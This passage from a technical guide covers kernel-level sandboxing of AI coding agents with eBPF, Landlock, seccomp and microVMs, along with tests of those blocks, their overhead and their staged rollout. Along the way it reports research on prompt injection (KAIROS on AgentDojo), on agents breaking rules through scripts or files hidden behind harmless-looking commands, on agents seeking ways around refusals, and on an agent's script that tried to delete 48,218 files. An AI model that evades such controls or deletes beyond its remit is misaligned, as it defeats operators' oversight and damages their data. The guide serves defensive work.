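In KAIROS, a policy decides the clear cases, and a language model or a person decides the rest by judging whether their purpose fits the user's task. Hempel and colleagues tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents read text with hidden malicious instructions. KAIROS reduced the share of successful attacks from 47.0% to 2.7%. Without attacks, the agents completed 85.1% of their tasks, compared with 82.7% for undefended agents. When the system refused everything that the policy couldn't decide, the agents completed only 42.7%, with no clear gain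 in security.

The judge can be fooled, because it reads text that an attacker may have written. Hempel and colleagues limit the damage by letting it decide only the cases that the policy leaves open. The same division works with eBPF, which enforces fixed limits in the kernel while a harness or proxy judges the actions those limits permit.

### Choosing a mechanism

Most of these mechanisms can run together, because an operation goes ahead only if all of them permit it. A launcher can label the agent for the eBPF enforcer, then apply a Landlock ruleset and a seccomp filter before `execve`. If someone detaches the eBPF programs by mistake, Landlock still protects everything outside the agent's directories.

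| Privilege | Control over the kernel | Rules needed | Trust in the workload | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No root | None, but Landlock is active | Permitted directories and ports | The agent may make mistakes | Landlock, directly or through a tool such as Nono, with a seccomp filter |
| No root | None, but the kernel is Linux 6.12 or later | Named hosts, or file changes that the developer can undo | The agent may run unreviewed packages | Sandlock |
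| Root | The administrator can switch on BPF LSM | Exceptions inside directories, exact addresses, or limits on programs that don't cooperate | The agent may run unreviewed packages, but not as root | An eBPF enforcer, with Landlock as a second layer |
| Permission to run virtual machines | Full control inside the virtual machine | Any of the above | The code may be hostile, or belong to several customers | A microVM, with file rules inside it and network rules on the host |
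| None, as on a managed service | None | Limits on remote data | Any | The provider's own isolation, and access keys with narrow permissions |
| Any | Any | Whether an action serves the user's purpose | Any | A check in the harness or proxy, or a person's approval, on top of another row |

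## Testing the block and measuring its cost

A log entry that records a refused deletion doesn't prove that the file survived. In Haesbaert's tests for Elastic, killing `touch` looked like a successful block, but the new file appeared on the disk anyway. Fournier warns that logs can also lose events under load. A good test therefore makes the forbidden call, checks what it returned, and examines the disk or the network.

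| Attempt by a labelled process | Expected result | What to check afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Delete `data.csv` | EPERM | The inode number and checksum haven't changed |
| Rename `new.csv` over `data.csv` | EPERM | Both files still exist with their old contents |
| Open `data.csv` for writing with `O_TRUNC` | EPERM | The checksum hasn't changed |
| Create `data/new.csv` | EPERM | The directory has no new name, not even for an empty file |
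| Connect to a forbidden address | EPERM | A test server at that address received no connection |
| Send on a connection opened before the rule | EPERM | The receiver got no more data |

A process without the agent's label should run the checks in the last column. Listing the directory isn't enough, because a truncated file keeps its name.

The return value alone can also mislead. In `/tmp`, the kernel returns EPERM when an ordinary user tries to delete another user's file, whether or not an enforcer is running. A connection to a port where nothing is listening fails with "connection refused", which a careless script could count as a block. Each forbidden call therefore needs a control that must succeed, such as the same call from an unlabelled process on a copy of the file.

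Galletta tested BPFence with seven pairs of programs. In each pair, one program reproduced an attack pattern and the other did something similar but legitimate. BPFence blocked or reported all seven attacks, and all seven legitimate programs finished. Each policy was specific to its attack, so the result shows that the policies worked as Galletta intended, but not how many other attacks they would catch.

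A small program that makes the blocked system call directly is a better test than a shell command. A command such as `cp` makes many system calls, and its exit status doesn't identify the one that failed.

### ContractWarden's 570 runs

Cui and colleagues judged ContractWarden mainly by return values and side effects. They defined 19 properties and tested each one 30 times, in random order, with a clean-up between tests. All 570 runs passed. Earlier sections covered the results for file operations, existing connections and failed start-ups. The other properties include these:

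| Property | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|
| Sibling processes | A process that read protected data loses network access, and its sibling keeps it |
| Exit of a child | A restricted child's exit doesn't restrict its parent |
| Reused process number | The new process doesn't get the old one's restrictions |
| Removed rule | The rule stops matching, but a process that has lost network access doesn't regain it |
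| Links and renames | Reaching a file by another name doesn't avoid its rule |

Another property is the limit on directory depth described earlier, where a pass confirms a known gap as well as a protection. The 570 passes therefore show that ContractWarden behaved as Cui and colleagues expected, but not all of them are blocked attacks.

Cui and colleagues also tested a version of ActPlane that they kept unchanged during the work. After confirming that it loaded and could refuse a call with EPERM, they ran it once on each property. It passed 9, failed 3, partly met 4 and didn't support 2. On the last, it behaved differently in a way they didn't count as a failure. The main causes included the missing check on sends, the empty file left by a refused create, and the lack of tracking through Unix sockets.

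The tests suit ContractWarden's aims. The properties don't cover all of ActPlane's rules about the order of events, such as requiring tests to run before a commit. A single run per property is weaker evidence for the nine passes than for the failures, because a test that passes once could still fail occasionally, while a missing check will be missing every time.

### What thirty clean runs show

Suppose a block fails in a fraction *f* of runs. If the runs are independent, the chance that *n* runs in a row show no failure is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that 30 clean runs leave plausible at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

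(1 − *f*)³⁰ = 0.05, so *f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

Each of ContractWarden's properties could therefore fail up to about 9.5% of the time, though the real rate may well be zero. If a block on deletions did fail that often, a script that tried to delete 48,218 files, as Claude Code's did, would delete about 4,600 of them.

The same formula gives the number of clean runs needed to rule out a given rate:

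| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs for 95% confidence | Clean runs for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Treating all 570 runs as one test would lower the limit to about 0.5%, but only for a fault that affects every property equally. A rare fault in the code that handles renames would appear only in the runs that rename files.

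The number of runs a test needs depends on the kind of fault. If the enforcer has no program on `inode_rename`, the first rename reveals the gap. Most of the failures described in earlier sections are like this, and thirty runs are plenty to find them. A race or a skipped eBPF program may occur only once in 100,000 calls, so thirty runs will almost certainly miss it.

Repeating a single call three million times would take only about 40 seconds, even at 13.4 microseconds per call, the highest median that ActPlane's developers measured for an open. But a simple loop on an idle machine produces almost the same timing each time, so its result is a poor guide to timing on a busy machine.

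### Making rare failures appear

*Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017), a textbook on programs that do several things at once, recommends making a rare bug more frequent before counting clean runs. If a better test raises the failure rate from 1% to 30%, 13 clean runs are enough for 99% confidence that a fix has helped, instead of more than 450. Most of the book's methods suit an enforcer:

| Method | How to apply it to an enforcer |
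|---|---|
| Add delays | Pause between the steps of a policy update while the agent's processes make forbidden calls |
| Increase the load | Run a parallel build on every processor during the test |
| Test one part alone | Start thousands of short-lived children that each try one deletion |
| Simulate unusual events | Make memory allocations fail, fill the maps, or stop the service halfway through an update |
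| Count near misses | Count the children that start without a label, even if they delete nothing |

Counting near misses can save a lot of time. The book describes a kernel bug that appeared about once in every hundred hours of testing, so confirming a fix would have taken almost 500 hours without a failure. A near miss, a related but harmless event, happened about once an hour. The developers counted these near misses instead, which let them find the cause in less than a week and gain confidence in the fix within a day.

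Adding log messages changes the timing and may hide a race, so the final test should use exactly the eBPF programs that will run in production.

Delays can also come from the scheduler, the part of the kernel that decides which thread runs next. *scx_chaos* (Hillion, 2025) presents a deliberately bad scheduler that can delay threads at random, slow down processors, or hold up a thread after it reaches a chosen kernel function. When Hillion ran the kernel's own cgroup tests with random delays of 100 to 200 milliseconds, the number of output lines containing "ok" fell from 559 to 147. The difference of 412 is not a count of bugs, because long delays can make a correct test time out, and the line counts include any "not ok" lines. For an enforcer, the important result is whether a protected file is deleted, since a slow machine may explain a timeout but not a deletion.

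The results also apply only to the kernel that ran the test. Datadog runs its tests on a wide range of kernels and distributions, and according to Fournier it counts a kernel as supported only if those tests include it. Its product tests itself when it starts and reports the result, which can reveal problems on a customer's machine that the company's tests missed.

### How agents respond to a refusal

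A block can protect a file but leave the agent stuck or lead it to try the same thing another way. Zheng and colleagues tested whether agents moved towards following a rule after ActPlane intervened. They took 38 rules from 15 repositories and had a coding agent write five traces (sequences of prompts, commands and file operations) for each rule.

Two of the five traces obeyed the rule but came close to breaking it or appeared to break it. The other three broke it through a direct tool call, a script, or a file hidden behind a harmless-looking command. Zheng and colleagues replayed each of the 190 traces, then let the tested agent take up to five more steps.

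| System | Correct outcomes | Violations handled correctly, out of 114 | Permitted traces left alone, out of 76 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern matching on tool calls | 45.3% | 38 | 48 |
| Prompt filter, in which a model judges each tool call | 48.4% | 44 | 48 |
| FIDES, which tracks data between tool calls | 48.9% | 41 | 52 |
| ActPlane with a bare error | 53.7% | 27 | 75 |
| ActPlane with an explanation | 75.8% | 86 | 58 |

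A system that never intervened would score 40%, because 76 of the 190 traces broke no rule. The checks on tool calls did only slightly better, mainly because they missed violations inside scripts and other files.

ActPlane also interfered with 18 of the 76 permitted traces. A language model had translated the rules into ActPlane's policy language, and 17 of the 18 errors came from translations that were too broad, while translations that were too narrow caused missed violations. When Zheng and colleagues gave the model the evidence from the 28 missed violations and let it revise each rule once, ActPlane handled 26 of those violations correctly. This shows the rules are easy to correct, but the test reused the traces that had prompted the corrections, so it doesn't show how the revised rules would handle other violations.

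The explanation made the largest difference. When ActPlane detected a violation and explained it, the agent complied in 86 of 88 cases (97.7%), compared with 27 of 86 (31.4%) when it received a bare error.

ActPlane's kernel programs report the number of the rule that matched. A user-space program looks up the rule's explanation and writes it to a file, and the harness passes it to the model. Another enforcer could do the same with a message such as "Blocked: agents can't change files in data/. Write new results to build/." Including the permitted alternative is useful because an agent that receives only "operation not permitted" from `rm` may try to overwrite the file instead.

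Zheng and colleagues also used a safety benchmark of 361 workplace tasks, in which a separate evaluator scored the final state of the workspace. A model wrote the rules from each task's description before the agent started. Without ActPlane, agents did something unsafe in 106 tasks. ActPlane stopped the unsafe operation in 78 of these (74%), but it also intervened in 16% of the tasks that agents had completed safely without it. Some of the 28 misses were uploads or database changes inside another service, which ActPlane's hooks didn't cover.

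### Language models as judges

A test program can easily check whether an error number is EPERM, but it is much harder to program a test for whether an agent has accepted a refusal and is now trying to comply. For the 190 traces, Zheng and colleagues used a language model to make that decision. The model received the trace, the correct label, and a record of what the enforcer and the agent did, then classified the outcome as a handled violation, a missed violation, a permitted action left alone, or a false alarm.

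People reviewed the cases the judge had marked as doubtful, plus 50 random ones, and agreed with the judge every time. By the formula above, 50 agreements are still consistent with an error rate of almost 6%. Zheng and colleagues also repeated the experiment with another model, and ActPlane scored 77.4%. In each version, the same model acted as both the agent and the judge, so the models may have judged their own behaviour too leniently.

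The judge's instructions are a bigger concern because they count a violation as handled if the system made the agent aware of it and the agent may then try to comply, even if the system ended the agent immediately. A clear explanation nearly meets this definition by itself, so the 97.7% probably overstates how often agents changed their behavior. Many ActPlane rules also only send a message and block nothing. Without the message, these rules have no visible effect, which may explain part of the gap between 97.7% and 31.4%.

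These percentages also don't measure how many files survived. ActPlane's kill action takes effect after the operation, so the judge can count a violation as handled even though the damage has already happened. To test a block on deletion, the administrator should rely on the error number and the checksum. A judge is useful for sorting transcripts by what the agent did next, such as asking the user or looking for a way around the block, as long as a person checks a sample.

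### What the checks cost

Zheng and colleagues measured how long individual calls take with ActPlane, using rules that never matched. The table gives the median time without ActPlane and the increase in the median with it, in microseconds (millionths of a second):

| Operation | Time without ActPlane | Added with 1 rule | Added with 32 rules | Added with 100 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a file | 0.58 | 0.66 | 6.34 | 12.82 |
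| Write | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Connect | 0.58 | 0.03 | 1.40 | 2.59 |
| Fork | 48.94 | 3.12 | 25.11 | 20.39 |
| Run a program | 248.30 | 15.65 | 66.56 | 68.73 |

Suppose an agent's test suite opens 10,000 files while 100 rules are active. Each open takes 13.40 microseconds instead of 0.58, so the total delay is 10,000 × (13.40 − 0.58) = 128,200 microseconds, or about 0.13 seconds. The opens take 23 times as long, but the user is unlikely to notice because a single response from the model takes between 2 and 10 seconds.

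Whole workloads slow down much less than single calls. With 32 rules, replaying an agent's 68 tool actions took 1.9% longer, and compiling the Linux kernel took 6.5% longer. With 100 rules, the slowdown was at most 8.4%. No rule matched in these tests either, so the results don't include the time an agent spends replanning after a refusal.

Cui and colleagues report much higher percentages for ContractWarden, from tests that did little except open, read and close files:

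| Test | Virtual machine, without and with ContractWarden | Slowdown | Hardware, without and with ContractWarden | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected file | 14.86 s and 16.62 s | 12.0% | 0.81 s and 1.28 s | 58.3% |
| Protected file | 14.95 s and 16.86 s | 12.9% | 0.83 s and 1.34 s | 61.5% |
| 14 files and directories | 10.88 s and 12.21 s | 12.3% | 0.99 s and 1.35 s | 35.8% |

The percentage slowdown is smaller in the virtual machine because the test was already so slow there without ContractWarden. For the unprotected file, ContractWarden added about 1.8 seconds in the virtual machine and 0.5 seconds on hardware. Cui and colleagues warn against comparing absolute times between the two platforms, but this example shows why a percentage measured on one can't predict the percentage on the other.

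The slowdown depends just as much on the type of work. ActPlane slowed the same file tests by 33 to 61% in the virtual machine and 137 to 179% on hardware, compared with at most 8.4% in its developers' own tests. File checks take up a larger share of the running time in a program that only opens files than in a compiler, which spends most of its time computing, or an agent, which spends most of its time waiting for the model.

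The hooks run for every process, so they also slow other programs on the machine. In a separate test on Linux 7.0, loading ContractWarden slowed an unlabelled process by 8 to 14%. Labelling the process but allowing all its actions raised the slowdown to between 20 and 35%. Adding the file rules made little further difference, so tracking the process slowed it more than checking the policy did.

Galletta found that, on a laptop, a BPFence rule on `file_open` that needed the file's path took 240 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) per call, about 70% of which was spent working out the path. The program took 71 nanoseconds when it didn't need the path, and 61 for a process that the policy didn't cover. These figures are a reason to check the label first, as the deletion program shown earlier does, and to use inode rules where they are sufficient. On a web server that handled about 156,000 requests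 per second, a BPFence policy reduced throughput by 5.5%.

An administrator can make the same measurement with counters that the kernel keeps for each eBPF program. Setting `kernel.bpf_stats_enabled` to 1 turns them on, and `bpftool prog show` prints them as `run_time_ns` and `run_cnt`. If a test raises `run_time_ns` by 2,400,000 and `run_cnt` by 10,000, the program took an average of 240 nanoseconds per run. The counters add a little overhead, so the administrator should turn them off afterwards.

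The counters don't show how much the enforcer slows a real job, so the administrator has to time the job with and without it. Cui and colleagues did this 30 times in random order after five warm-up runs, and compared each protected run with an unprotected run from the same round. This keeps a gradual change, such as a processor slowing down as it heats up, from being mistaken for a slowdown caused by the enforcer. Fournier also advises measuring memory use under real load.

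### Observing first, then refusing

A policy can pass every test and still block legitimate work that the tests didn't cover. The safest way to find such cases is to run a trial that logs violations without blocking them, as suggested earlier for deletions.

Arges, Zaman and Islam, in *How Cloudflare responded to the "Copy Fail" Linux vulnerability*, describe doing this across a very large network. Copy Fail, which became public on 29 April 2026, was a kernel flaw that let an ordinary user become root through AF_ALG, the kernel's cryptography interface, which Borkmann's example program blocks. Cloudflare couldn't replace the kernel on all its servers at once. Removing the faulty kernel module would have been quicker, but some of the company's software depended on AF_ALG. The first attempt at a fix caused a dependency conflict in a test data centre that evening, and the engineers reversed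 it before it reached production.

They then wrote a BPF LSM program for the `socket_bind` hook. It lets a short list of programs use AF_ALG, refuses everyone else, and ignores all other kinds of socket. Cloudflare introduced it in two stages:

1. On the afternoon of 30 April, the engineers deployed an eBPF tool that only counted which programs created AF_ALG sockets. Within hours they had data from hundreds of thousands of servers, which confirmed that one known internal service was the only legitimate user.
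2. That evening, they turned on the refusals through a separate switch.

They could check a server by running one harmless line of Python that tries to bind an AF_ALG socket. If the block is working, the attempt should fail with "Operation not permitted". They also confirmed on a test machine that the attack no longer worked. The program protected servers that were still waiting for a new kernel, and the normal cycle of restarts resumed on 4 May.

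An agent's file policy is harder to introduce than Cloudflare's socket restriction, because Cloudflare had to find only one legitimate user of one kind of socket, while an agent may have good reasons to delete files in dozens of directories. A few hours of observation won't include a monthly release or a rare package update, so the trial should cover at least one of each kind of job the agent will do.

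During the trial, the eBPF program can count the operations it would have refused in each directory and store the counts in a map. This is better than sending a record of each one to user space, because a full buffer can lose records. The program already does nearly all the work it will do once it enforces the block, so the administrator can also measure its overhead at this stage. The files are not yet protected, so the agent should work on copies or on data with a recent snapshot.

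Observation can't show how an agent will react to a refusal. If a build deletes a protected file during the trial, the deletion succeeds and the build continues. With enforcement on, the build might stop, or the agent might spend an hour looking for a way around the rule. The administrator should therefore turn on enforcement for one or two agents first, review what they do after each EPERM, and correct the policy before extending it to the rest.

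A single map entry can switch the enforcer between observing and refusing, so the administrator can undo a bad policy within seconds. Only root should be able to change the entry. The launcher should check it before starting an agent, so that the agent doesn't work on important data while the enforcer is only observing.
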